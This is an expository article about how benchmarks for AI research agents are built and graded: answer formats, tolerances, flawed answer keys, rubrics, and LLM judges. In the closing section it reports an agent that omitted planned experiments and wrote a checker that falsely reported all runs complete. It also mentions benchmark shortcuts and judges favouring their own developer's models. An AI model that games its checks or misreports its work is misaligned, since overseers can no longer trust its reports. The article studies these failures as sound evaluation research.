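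These cases are clear failures, but the 68% is harder to interpret. A trace seems to count as ignoring evidence if it contains even one unused result, so an agent that collects more evidence has more chances to be counted. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the three models, had the highest rate, 81%, while GPT-OSS-120B had 35%. Agents also ignored evidence more often in routine tasks (82%) than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%), and routine work produces many results that nobody needs again.

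The labelling probably raises the number too. The labelling model was instructed to include only links that the text explicitly supported and to leave out uncertain ones, so a result that an agent used without mentioning would look ignored. Three experts agreed with 95.7% of the labels and links in a sample of 25 traces, but checking the included links doesn't show how many are missing.

The 26% isn't a success rate either, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to revise it. The share of traces with an unresolved contradiction is easier to interpret, because in those traces the agent had evidence against a hypothesis but neither revised nor replaced it. This share was 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B. All three are older than the top models on SciLaws-Bench, so current rates may differ.

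Ríos-García and colleagues argue that a correct answer from such a process isn't justified, and that the process's reliability on new problems is unknown. Their repeated runs partly support the second point. In the areas that required testing hypotheses, the probability that an agent succeeded in all four attempts was below 10%. But the runs don't show that ignoring evidence caused the failures, and the best model ignored evidence most often.

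### Is prediction enough?

One could reply that science needs laws that predict, and that it hardly matters whether they match an answer key. *Model Discovery Agent* takes roughly this position. It scores models by their predictions for new experiments and doesn't require them to recover a unique true mechanism, because different hidden mechanisms can produce similar results even when an experimenter intervenes in the system.

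I find this convincing when the test covers the situations in which people will use the law. If two laws agree on every experiment anyone could run, there is no scientific reason to mark one wrong. Prediction can also be the fairer measure when a submission is almost right. In one chemistry problem, the program in *Model Discovery Agent* submitted the true reaction law multiplied by three unnecessary factors. Its error was 0.033, below the benchmark's limit of 0.05, but a strict check of structure would have given it the same score as a completely wrong law.

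The answer also depends on which experiments the test includes. An intervention can often separate two explanations that observation alone can't, so a test made up of interventions is much more demanding than one that uses more data of the same kind. Good predictions on one test also don't guarantee good results in a different use. The transformer passed a test on new orbits but failed when asked for forces instead of positions. GPT-5.5's quadratic would pass a test on any year between 1958 and 2026 but could mislead someone planning for 2100.

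Predictions are also a poor substitute for evidence when nobody knows the answer. A benchmark can check a lucky guess against the hidden law, but a scientist who gets a new law from an agent has no known answer to check it against, and the measurements that would test it may take years. Until then, the scientist has to judge the law by the experiments behind it, and has little reason to trust it if the agent dismissed its own data when they contradicted the law.

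## How are real research results turned into questions with a checkable answer?

Benchmark makers can ask an agent to work out a real study's result from the data, instead of inventing a hidden law for it to find. A program can check the answer only if it has a suitable form, and most benchmarks use one of five forms.

| Answer | Example | How a program checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | A trained model's accuracy | It must fall within a tolerance |
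| Label | The tissue a sample came from | It must match the key |
| Formula | The quality of a quantum state as a function of the error rate | Algebra software compares it with the correct formula |
| Function | Python code that calculates a physical quantity | The program runs it on test inputs |
| Data file | A table of gene activity | The program compares its entries with the published ones |

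Labels are the easiest answers to guess, but their answer key can be unusually reliable. According to Vals AI, Anthropic's BioMysteryBench gives the agent real biological data with information such as a sample's origin removed, and the agent has to recover it by analysis. The answer key is a record of where the sample came from, so it doesn't depend on anyone having analysed the data correctly.

### From a finding to a question

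Suppose a paper reports that soaking seeds in warm water makes them sprout 2.5 days sooner on average. Asking how many days sooner the soaked seeds sprout is better than asking whether soaking helps, because an agent that never opened the data would get the yes-or-no question right at least half the time. The question also has to say what to do with seeds that never sprouted, because they have no sprouting time to average.

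The makers then need a tolerance. To choose one, they can rerun the analysis in several reasonable ways and with some likely mistakes. Say the reasonable analyses give 2.4 to 2.6 days, while forgetting to exclude a mouldy batch gives 3.1. A tolerance of 0.2 days accepts answers from 2.3 to 2.7, which includes all the reasonable analyses and excludes the mistake. If the mistake gave 2.6, no tolerance would work and the makers would have to ask a different question.

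OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* describes a similar procedure for 129 biology problems. The makers check that analyses with reasonable differences produce accepted numbers, and that plausible but incorrect analyses fail.

If every value in some range seems equally likely to an agent that ignores the data, its chance of passing is

chance = width of the accepted range / width of the plausible range

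The accepted range for the seeds is 0.4 days wide, so an agent that guesses at random between 0 and 10 passes 4% of the time. If it knows enough about seeds to expect an effect of 1 to 4 days, its chance rises to 13%. With five independent guesses between 0 and 10, at least one passes 18% of the time. Requiring a correct answer to a second, equally hard question as well cuts the chance for a single attempt from 4% to 0.16%, provided that guessing one answer doesn't help with the other.

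Multiple choice makes guessing much easier. BixBench, which the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2025, contains nearly 300 questions about short biological data analyses. The best models at the time got 17% right when they had to write the answer themselves, and did no better than chance when they chose from a list. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so a multiple-choice score can be higher than 17% without showing any ability.

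### Reproducing a paper from its own code

In *CORE-Bench*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) gave agents the code and data from published papers and asked questions about the code's output. For example, an agent might have to report a neural network's accuracy after the tenth round of training. At the hardest level, the agent gets no instructions beyond the project's README file, so it has to install the right software and work out how to run the code. Each paper has at least one question whose answer is hard to guess, and the agent passes only if it answers all of the paper's questions correctly.

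Some programs use random numbers and give a slightly different result each time. Siegel and colleagues therefore ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the result of one more run 95% of the time. For three runs, the standard formula is

mean ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3)

where s is the standard deviation of the results. If the three runs gave accuracies of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84, s would be 0.02 and the interval would run from 0.72 to 0.92. It is this wide because three runs say little about how much the results vary. An agent that knew roughly how accurate such networks usually are could easily guess a number inside it. Fortunately, only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. For the rest, the interval has no width.

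The best agent in 2024 passed 21% of the hardest tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports results for newer agents on a corrected version of the benchmark with 39 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all of them, and several other agents passed 38. The harness still mattered a lot for some models. GPT-5.4 passed 95% of the tasks in Codex CLI but only 51% in CORE-Agent, the harness in which Opus passed every task.

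An agent with a perfect score on CORE-Bench can rerun code that is already known to run. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that the benchmark draws its papers from CodeOcean, a site for sharing runnable research code, so the selection favours work that is already reproducible. Most real code is harder to rerun. In one survey that Siegel and colleagues cite, 1,480 of 2,000 studies could not be reproduced even though their data and code were available. Someone who asks an agent to reproduce a paper usually wants to know whether the paper can be reproduced at all. Another benchmark, REPRO-Bench, comes closer to testing this, because it deliberately includes social science papers that reproduce badly and has the agent rate each paper's reproducibility from 1 to 4.

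### Physics answers that are hard to guess

Many correct answers in physics are simple values such as 0, 1/2 or π, which a model could guess. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) collected 71 unpublished problems from more than 50 physicists, who chose answers that depend on the details of a particular system. A typical answer is a number with several decimal places or a long formula. Where only a yes-or-no question made sense, the physicists asked several related ones and required every answer to be right. Random guesses at five such questions would all be right about 3% of the time.

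One problem that Zhu and colleagues published shows why the form of the answer matters. Part of it asks how accurately a small quantum circuit prepares a certain state if each of its two main gates suffers an error with probability p. There are 15 equally likely errors, but three of them leave this particular state unchanged. The probability that a gate does no damage is therefore 1 − 12p/15, and the answer for both gates is

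F = (1 − 12p/15)²

An agent that overlooked the harmless errors would submit (1 − p)². When p is 0.01, the correct formula gives 0.984 and the wrong one gives 0.980. Both would pass if the question asked for a number and allowed a 1% error, but comparing the formulas shows that the agent's is wrong. The answer to the full problem is a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials, which nobody is likely to guess.

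The physicists set a separate tolerance for each approximate number, and exact values must match to 12 significant digits. Algebra software compares formulas, with extra routines for difficult cases. If a formula is too complicated to compare this way, the model submits a Python function, and the grader runs it on inputs the physicists chose, including extreme ones.

Each problem took more than 40 hours of expert work. Abram criticises the benchmark as expensive, dependent on individual researchers' biases and opaque in its grading. The grading is opaque because Zhu and colleagues keep 70 of the answers private to prevent leakage.

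GPT-5 had the best scores in 2025, 5.7% without tools and 12.6% with code and web search. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* now lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 35.7% on the original problems and no agent harness. Models do better on CritPt v2, a revised version that lets them run code. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, seven leading models solved 30 of its 70 problems in all five attempts, so each must have scored at least 43%. The company doesn't say how much of the difference comes from the revised problems and how much from the code.

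### A data file as the answer

A single number shows little about a long analysis, so *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) asks for the files that the analysis produces along the way. The agent receives the raw data from one of 20 biology studies and must produce between 4 and 14 files, such as a table showing which genes became more active. A program compares each file with the one the original researchers published.

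It uses up to four measures, depending on the file. Three are versions of the F1 score, which measure whether the file has the right rows and columns, the right labels (such as cell types) or the right regions of the genome. The remaining measure is for numerical values, and is called the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2 × covariance / (variance of agent's values + variance of published values + (difference between the means)²)

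Unlike an ordinary correlation, the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) falls if the agent's numbers are on the wrong scale. If the published values are 1, 2 and 3 and the agent submits 2, 4 and 6, the ordinary correlation is 1 but the CCC is only 0.36.

The program multiplies the measures, and a file passes if the product is at least 0.8. A table that scores 0.92 on each of its rows, columns and values fails, because the product is 0.78.

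Koch and colleagues based the pass mark on expert ratings. Biologists rated 25 files from 1 to 5, where 4 or more meant that any differences from the published file didn't change its main interpretation. Files rated 4 or more had an average score of 0.80, which became the pass mark. Using the average is odd because some of the files the experts accepted must score below it, unless they all scored the same. The benchmark therefore probably fails some good work, although 25 files are too few to show how much.

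GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score in August 2026, with an average of 48% of the files in each task passing. Kimi K3 scored 47%. Claude Opus 5 scored 41%, partly because it put some files in the wrong format on three tasks. The score therefore also measures how well an agent follows formatting instructions.

Models averaged 10% on tasks with more than 100 GB of raw data and 37% on tasks with less than 50 GB. Koch and colleagues also suggest that errors accumulate in long analyses, but the evidence for this is mixed. Files one step from the raw data passed 30% of the time, compared with 44% for files two steps away and 24% for files three or more steps away. The files at each distance differ in type, which may matter more than the number of steps.

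### Seventy research workflows

The team behind the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench worked with scientists on Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers fields from astronomy to neuroscience. Its 70 tasks include reconstructing images, calibrating sensors and proving theorems. Each task has its own tests, and the agent must pass all of them. The tests run in a separate container that the agent can't reach. They can only catch mistakes their writers thought of.

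At the release in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 passed 30.0% of its attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4% and Claude Fable 5 21.4%. With only 70 tasks, each score has a margin of error of up to about 11 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

Scientists proposed 920 tasks, and reviewers rejected any that leading agents could already solve easily, so the 30% score doesn't measure the share of scientific computing that agents can do. The makers plan to keep rejecting such tasks with each release, so a future score of 30% could come from much more capable agents.

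### A score to beat instead of a key

Some research has no correct answer, but some methods work better than others. A benchmark for this kind of work can compare the agent's result with one that people achieved, instead of using an answer key.

*ResearchGym* (2026) starts with published AI papers. It removes each paper's own method but keeps the research goal, the measures of success and the results of earlier methods, or baselines. It also replaces the paper's row in the results tables with an empty one for the agent. The agent's results can then be compared with both the baselines and the withheld method. An agent running GPT-5 improved on the baselines in only 1 of 15 evaluations and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Yet in one run it beat the withheld method from a paper that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, selected as a spotlight in 2025.

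Newer agents beat human-built references more often. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) compared 11 agents with such references on six tasks in AI development. On five of the tasks, at least one agent beat the reference. None did on the sixth, post-training, which turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. In pre-training, where a model learns to predict text, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a perplexity of 12.77, compared with 14.17 for the reference. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

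The advantages of this design are that the agent can use any method, an original idea isn't marked wrong for being different, and there is no maximum score. But a win can mean several things, some less impressive than they sound.

An agent's win over the human method may be luck. When results are noisy, an equally good method will win about half the time. On another *Singularity-Bench* task, Opus 5.5 beat Claude Code by 0.468 to 0.438. It did worse at writing efficient low-level code, but solved three of six bug-fixing runs while Claude Code solved two. Repeating those six runs could easily reverse the result.

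A few benchmarks can also account for most of an average improvement. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), four agents tried to improve on published machine-learning results for 20 scientific benchmarks, and all four did so on average. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest average improvement, 10.4%, but most of it came from three benchmarks, and it averaged about 5% on the other 17. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower average (9.6%) but was the best agent on nine benchmarks, compared with six for Opus.

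The strength of the published baseline also matters. Researchers often publish a baseline to show that a problem can be solved, without spending weeks tuning it. An agent that does the tuning has produced something useful but may not have had a new idea. It also has an advantage over the original researchers, because someone has already found the problem, collected the data and decided how to measure success. A clear, repeated win shows that the agent can improve a method by a given measure, but not that it could have done the original research.

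### Wrong answer keys

A benchmark that grades against an answer key is only as reliable as that key. CORE-Bench was unusually well placed to have a correct one, because its makers had run all the code themselves. Even so, Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of its 45 hardest tasks, including wrong answers, badly worded questions and tasks that were impossible to solve. Twenty tasks also allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an old output file without running anything.

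These errors came to light only when agents got good, because a weak agent fails long before a wrong answer key could matter. When a strong agent fails, a wrong key is a plausible explanation. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the programmer Nicholas Carlini found Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in the harness the benchmark's makers had used, especially after a few grading errors had been fixed.

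Errors in the answer key also limit what a high score can mean. If 5 of 45 answers in the key are wrong, an agent that does everything correctly scores 89%. An agent that scores higher must have matched some of the wrong answers, perhaps by making the same mistake as the benchmark's makers.

The best-known dispute over an answer key is about Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. In 2025 FutureHouse reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. A cleaned version, HLE-Diamond, now has 1,000 questions.

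Selecting questions for difficulty probably contributes to this. Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models got wrong, but a correct answer is also marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong key, and models correctly answer 90% of the other 950. The filter would keep the 95 sound questions that the models failed and all 50 faulty ones, raising the share of wrong keys from 5% to 34%. Terminal-Bench-Science also selects for difficulty, so its separate reviews of the science and the tests are especially important.

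### When several analyses are defensible

An answer key can also be too narrow without being wrong. In a project published in 2018 by the psychologist Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 research teams used the same football data to test whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams had made different but defensible choices, for example about which other factors to adjust for. A benchmark that used any one team's answer as its key would mark many competent analysts wrong.

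Benchmark makers can prevent this by telling the agent which analysis to do. In BixBench3, the instructions specify the tools, settings and filtering rules, because a valid alternative analysis could produce a file on a different scale and be marked wrong. This makes the grading fair, but as Koch and colleagues acknowledge, the benchmark then can't test whether an agent would choose a sensible analysis. It also repeats any mistakes in the original study's methods.

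Another approach is to leave the choice to the agent and accept a range of answers. *GeneBench-Pro* gives the agent little more than a short description and the quantity to estimate, and sets a tolerance meant to cover reasonable alternatives. Its data are simulated, so its makers can adjust a problem until the tolerance covers them. With real data like the football records, a tolerance wide enough for every defensible answer might accept almost any answer.

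BLADE, a benchmark from 2024, compares an agent's analysis choices with those of experts. Several experts independently analysed the same data, and the benchmark lists their decisions, such as which variables to include and which statistical model to use. The agent gets credit for decisions that match a justified one on the list. This tests judgement more directly, but a good choice that none of the experts considered may get no credit.

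### Does this leave only questions with short answers?

One objection to these benchmarks is that they measure whatever is easy to mark, and their selection is strict. Siegel and colleagues chose 90 papers from 5,090 projects on CodeOcean, requiring code that ran in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command and gave nearly the same result every time. These criteria exclude any study that takes months of computing or whose main result is a new way of thinking about a problem.

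A question with a short answer can still take a long time to solve. A GeneBench-Pro problem ends in a single estimate, but its makers think an expert would need 10 to 40 hours to reach it. In BixBench3, the average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. Longer answers aren't necessarily better evidence, because an open-ended report needs a grader who can recognise good work.

The more serious loss is that whoever writes the question has already done part of the research. In the seed example, the agent learns from the question that it should measure sprouting time and that the data contain an answer. A scientist with the same data would have to decide what to ask, and might conclude that the experiment was too small to show anything. Benchmark makers could fix part of this by including datasets for which the correct answer is that the data are inconclusive, much as REPRO-Bench includes papers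 that don't reproduce. The ability to choose a worthwhile question is harder to test this way, because there is no answer key for it.

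## How are open-ended research reports graded?

When an agent chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions, a simple program can't grade the result, so an LLM judge usually does. Benchmarks differ mainly in how much of a known answer the judge has. In some, the judge compares the agent's conclusion with a published one. Others have no expected conclusion, so the judge assesses the evidence or checks conditions that a scientist set in advance.

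### Comparing a conclusion with a published one

*DiscoveryBench* (2024) takes 264 tasks from published research in fields such as sociology and biology. The agent receives one or more datasets and a question, and answers in ordinary language. The benchmark splits an answer into claims, each with a context (where or for whom it holds), a set of variables and a relationship between them. "Among men under 20, the popularity of product A rises with age" is one such claim. A version of GPT-4 separates the claims, matches them to the published ones by context, and computes

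score = context F1 × average of (variable F1 × relationship score)

The average covers only the claims whose contexts match. The relationship score is 100 for an exact match, 50 for a vaguer relationship that includes the right one, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the published answer also includes the claim that popularity falls with age among men over 40. An agent reports only that popularity "changes with age" among men under 20. It found one of the two contexts, so its context F1 is 0.67. It scores 1 for naming the right variables, but only 50 for the relationship, which it described vaguely. Its overall score is 0.67 × 1 × 50, or about 33.

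The formula also penalises true findings that the original study didn't report. If an agent gives both published claims and adds a correct one about women, only two of its three contexts match. Its context F1 drops to 0.8, and its score drops from 100 to 80.

In 2024 the best score was about 25, from an agent that was told its score after each attempt and could try again. *Agentics 2.0* (2026) cites 33.7 as the best result in AstaBench, a later collection of tests. These scores look worse than they are because the formula multiplies its three parts, so an agent that got 70% on each would score only 34.

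Some of the questions also give away much of the answer. One question is how socioeconomic status affects college completion for women compared with men, and the answer is that the effect is stronger for women. An agent could guess that without opening the data. *GenoMAS* (2025) points out that many questions name the variables and some hint at the direction of the relationship, so a guess that repeats the question can score well. In the original tests, Llama 3 scored 11.5 without the data and between 11.5 and 13.5 with the data in the ordinary harnesses. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026) notes that a matching conclusion also doesn't show that the agent did the analysis correctly.

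*HeurekaBench* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) uses a more lenient comparison. Its 50 open-ended questions come from findings in cell biology that human reviewers had reproduced by running the original code. GPT-4o breaks the agent's answer and the published one into small facts, such as a condition or a trend, and rates their overlap from 1 to 5. An answer gets a 5 only if it contains every published fact and contradicts none. Extra findings don't lower the score unless they conflict with the published answer.

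That removes the penalty for finding something new, but it may reward an agent for listing as many plausible claims as it can. The judge is also given only the final answer, so it can't check whether the extra findings came from the data.

### Weighted rubrics based on a paper

A rubric can cover the work behind a conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. The agent sees each paper but not its rubric, which the team wrote with one of the paper's authors. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items. An agent passes some items if it wrote the right code, some if the code ran, and others if the results match the paper's.

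Each rubric is a tree, and each branch has a weight for its importance. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the branches or items below it. Here is a small invented rubric for the study of soaked seeds described earlier:

```
Whole report
├── Data preparation (weight 1)
│   ├── Excludes the mouldy batch (weight 1)
│   └── Explains how it treats seeds that never sprouted (weight 1)
└── Findings (weight 3)
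    ├── Concludes that soaking speeds up sprouting by about 2.5 days (weight 2)
    └── Shows that the effect is larger in older seeds (weight 1)
```

Suppose an agent excludes the mouldy batch and finds the effect of 2.5 days, but fails the other two items. It gets 1/2 for data preparation and 2/3 for findings. Its total is (1 × 1/2 + 3 × 2/3) / 4, or 62.5%.

A second agent prepares the data perfectly, then notices that the soaked seeds stood next to a heater. When it compares only trays at the same temperature, the effect disappears. If the original researchers overlooked the heater, this is the better report by far. But it fails both items under findings and scores 25%.

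PaperBench mostly avoids this problem because its agents are supposed to reproduce a particular paper. The problem is more serious in *ResearchClawBench* (2026), where the agent has to do the research from the raw data and related literature without seeing the paper. The benchmark's 40 tasks cover ten fields. In one task, the agent uses measurements of two black holes to set limits on hypothetical light particles. Reading and summarising the measurements correctly has a weight of 0.20, and working out which particle masses they rule out has a weight of 0.30.

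A total of 50 points means the report's evidence is as good as the hidden paper's, and stronger evidence can earn more. But every item is based on something in the paper, so a discovery like the heater would earn no points. *ResearchClawBench* acknowledges that judging new conclusions will take a more reliable method than rubrics built around existing papers.

The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 21.5 points. The most common failures included using a different protocol, baseline or validation from the paper's, though some of those choices may have been defensible. Other failures were omissions. In a task on quantum circuits, for example, the highest-scoring agent found the main trend and earned 47 of 50 points for one item, but it left out a required error model and several checks, and its total was 27.45.

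The reports looked much better than they scored. A separate rating for professionalism was above 70 for every agent in that comparison.

### Grading the evidence for the agent's own claims

*TruthInsightBench* is designed to grade reports without an expected finding. The agent gets data and a neutral research goal, decides what to claim, and may report that there is no effect. A judge then grades each claim on 29 items, giving full, half or no credit. A test counts only if the agent ran it, so proposing one earns no credit. The table shows the average points per claim for the four agents in the benchmark's first test.

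| What the items assess | Points available | Points earned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the evidence is traceable and supports the claim | 45 | 35–36 |
| Novelty | 10 | 8–9 |
| Controls | 15 | about 2 |
| Robustness to changes in the data or method | 15 | 1–2 |
| Falsifiability | 5 | 1–2 |
| Whether the claim holds on other data | 10 | about 0 |

Controls would have revealed the heater's effect. One rubric item requires a comparison that should show no effect, such as one between two groups of unsoaked seeds in the same two places. If the group near the heater still sprouts 2.5 days sooner, soaking isn't the cause. Under this rubric, the agent that noticed the heater would earn points for its discovery instead of losing them.

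In one of the real tasks, a curve contains sharp spikes that could come from a physical resonance or from how the software fills gaps between data points. Comparing different ways of filling the gaps would help show which. The four agents scored between 50.9 and 59.9 on this task.

The overall averages mentioned earlier, 58.4 to 60.3 out of 100, are higher than the table might suggest. The total is

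total = 0.6 × best claim + 0.2 × second-best claim + bonuses − penalties

Even this benchmark depends partly on a known answer, because it gives a bonus of up to 10 points for matching findings in the original study. It gives another bonus of up to 10 for making several adequate claims. The two best claims contributed about 44 points on average, so the bonuses must have contributed about 15. At least 5 of those came from matching the original study, because the other bonus stops at 10.

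The lack of controls is striking, but it may not be typical of today's best agents. All four agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mid-range model, and none of them saw the 29 items. The near-zero score for other data is partly because some tasks come with only one dataset, and an agent working in a single session can't prove that it chose its criteria before seeing the results. Nobody has yet compared the judge's grades with those of human experts.

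### Conditions set by a scientist

Lee and colleagues' benchmark asks agents to write follow-up papers on unpublished research directions. The scientist behind each direction said what a successful paper would need. Claude Opus 5 turned these conditions into a task description and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 corrections. Unlike the agents in *TruthInsightBench*, these agents are told all the conditions at the start.

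About half of the tasks are exploratory, like the earlier example about noise in quantum computing. For that task, the rubric can require a sound way of measuring the limit without specifying the result.

A valid paper must pass an integrity check, include all the required materials and meet the scientist's conditions for success. None of the 135 papers was valid, because none met every condition for success. Only one, by GPT-6 Astra, included all the required materials. The table shows how close some of the agents came, and its middle column covers both materials and success conditions.

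| Model | Items passed | Papers passing at least 90% of the success items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.0% | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.9% | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 71.0% | 2 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.9% | 0 of 15 |

A score of zero is less surprising when a paper has to pass every item. An agent with an independent 84% chance of passing each item on a 20-item rubric would pass them all only 3% of the time. Some items are also more about record-keeping than science. The judge found inadequate files or records in 128 papers, for example because they lacked a plan dated before the experiments, and found that 83 papers missed the scientific targets.

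This method can also penalize an honest negative result. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline in one test but lost to it in another and did worse on all three new materials. It reported these shortcomings and submitted the paper. Lee and colleagues fairly criticize the agent for giving up when it had no time limit. But some research targets are unreachable, and an agent that showed this convincingly might still fail.

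### Does the judge agree with experts?

All of these scores depend on the judge. The usual test is to have experts grade some of the same work and count how often the judge agrees with them, but this can make a poor judge look good. If 80% of the items deserve to pass, a judge that passes everything is right 80% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

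Suppose an expert and a judge each grade 100 items. The expert passes 80 and the judge passes 90. They agree on 76 passes and 6 failures, so the observed agreement is 82%. If the judge had assigned its 90 passes at random, both would pass an item 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time and both would fail one 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 74%, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.31. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a judge that passes everything.

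Experts don't always agree with each other either, so a judge's kappa means little without the kappa between experts. The table shows both for three studies. *BLUEX v2* (2026) graded answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, *DeepSurvey* (2026) graded AI-written literature surveys, and Huang and colleagues graded the formulas in SciLaws-Bench.

| What the judge graded | Judge and human | Two humans |
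| --- | --- | --- |
| Exam answers (*BLUEX v2*) | 0.64–0.69 | 0.82 |
| Literature surveys (*DeepSurvey*) | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Scientific validity of formulas (Huang and colleagues) | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Structure of formulas (Huang and colleagues) | 0.84 | 0.74–0.90 |

The last row uses a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements much more than small ones, so the judge can have a kappa of 0.84 for structure even though it matched the experts' exact level only two-thirds of the time. Panigrahi and colleagues' judge reached a weighted kappa of 0.85 against the combined ratings of 11 biologists, but they tested it on only 25 answers.

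Entire research reports are harder to judge. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), people with graduate-level training and GPT-5.5 compared the same pairs of AI-written reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual person 68% of the time, more often than two people agreed with each other. But the study used only ten pairs, so the uncertainty range is 54% to 80%, and guessing would give 50%. Agreement with people is also a low standard when they often disagree with each other.

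A judge that works well on human writing may do worse on text written by a model. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) tested four judges on reports about humanitarian emergencies. All four agreed with human labels at least 70% of the time, but only Gemini 3.7 Flash had a kappa of at least 0.7. Another judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, had a kappa of 0.76 on professional reports and 0.47 on machine-written ones. Benchmark makers therefore need to validate a judge on the kind of report it will grade.

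### Which mistakes matter most?

A judge that makes random mistakes can still rank submissions correctly. The PaperBench judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, made the same decision as a human grader on 83% of items. If its mistakes were random, a submission that deserved 80% would get about 70% and one that deserved 20% would get about 30%, so both scores would move towards the middle but stay in the same order.

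Under an all-or-nothing rule, one mistake in grading an item can change a paper's overall grade. Lee and colleagues had two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each grade 52 papers four times. Opus was slightly more consistent on individual items, but it gave the same overall grade all four times for only 58% of papers, while Astra did so for 87%. The researchers chose Astra, and an item passes only if Astra passes it in at least three of four gradings.

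A systematic bias is worse, because it can favour one agent over another no matter how many items there are. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) lists several biases found in earlier studies, including a preference for longer answers and for the judge's own writing. The order in which a judge sees two answers can also change which one it prefers.

Judges often favour models from their own developer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked answers to medical questions. On average, judges placed answers from their own developer's models 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. A rubric made little difference. Judges favoured their own model's answers by 1.22 positions with a rubric and 1.26 without one.

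Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on criteria that a program can check, so there was no room for differences in taste. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly mark a criterion as met when the answer was their own. An ability to recognise real strengths in their own family's work that other judges miss would not explain these errors. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points.

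A bias that large could decide the ranking in the follow-up papers, where GPT-6 Astra graded its own work and finished 3.6 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Astra may well be the better agent, but the expert check can't show whether it is, because it included no papers by Astra. The finding that no paper met every condition is more reliable, since favouritism would have made Astra's papers more likely to pass.

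The simplest protection is to use a judge from a different model family than the agents. *TruthInsightBench*, for example, used GLM-5.1 to grade agents running DeepSeek. That isn't possible when a benchmark compares models from every major developer. Combining several judges helps, but Pombal and colleagues found that it doesn't remove the bias completely. When the judge compares two reports, it can grade each pair in both orders.

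Scoring rules can limit the advantage of longer reports. *TruthInsightBench* merges repeated claims and caps the bonus for making many claims. Narrow grading questions also help because they leave less room for the judge's preferences. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, adopted yes-or-no scores after comparing three judges with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 rubric decisions.

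### Is checking easier than producing?

The main argument for using LLM judges is that checking work is usually easier than producing it. For example, factoring a large number can take years, but multiplying the factors to check the answer takes an instant. If research is similar, a judge can grade an agent as capable as itself, or perhaps a more capable one.

Grading research can take much less time than doing it. The nine agents in Into the Unknown spent 1,943 hours on their 135 papers, and the judge graded them in 63 hours. It was that fast partly because scientists had already decided what to look for. Starace and colleagues spent several weeks on each PaperBench rubric. Even with the rubric, an expert can need tens of hours to grade one attempt, while reproducing a paper takes at least several days of work. PaperBench's LLM judge cost about $66 per attempt.

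To test how good these quick judgements were, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to review three papers each, without telling them which agents wrote them, and then split the reviews into separate points. The rubrics covered every point about whether a paper had followed the research direction, and the judge agreed with all 41. On the papers' major weaknesses, it agreed with about 80% of the points that the rubrics covered. On scientific quality and impact, it agreed with only 64–69%, and the rubrics missed up to a quarter of the points.

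Even the perfect agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Lee and colleagues describe the points as criticisms, and a judge that failed every paper would agree with most of them. They don't report a kappa, which would have shown whether the judge could also recognise success.

In one case, a scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The judge gave the paper high marks on the two relevant items because it compared its method with several others. Both described the paper accurately, but only the scientist noticed that the comparisons didn't support its argument.

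Agents are also poor at checking their own work. Lee and colleagues examined the records of 64 submissions and found that the agent had been too lenient with itself in 58 of them. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that ran them. It then wrote a checker that used the program's list instead of the original plan, so the checker reported that all 41 runs were complete despite the missing experiments. The agent kept relying on this checker in later reviews.

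Other mistakes don't show in the report. If an agent never notices the heater, its report on the seeds can be clear and consistent, with every number matching the code. To find the mistake, a judge would have to do the research itself. It would need to suspect that something other than soaking had made the seeds sprout sooner, then use the data to compare the trays by temperature.

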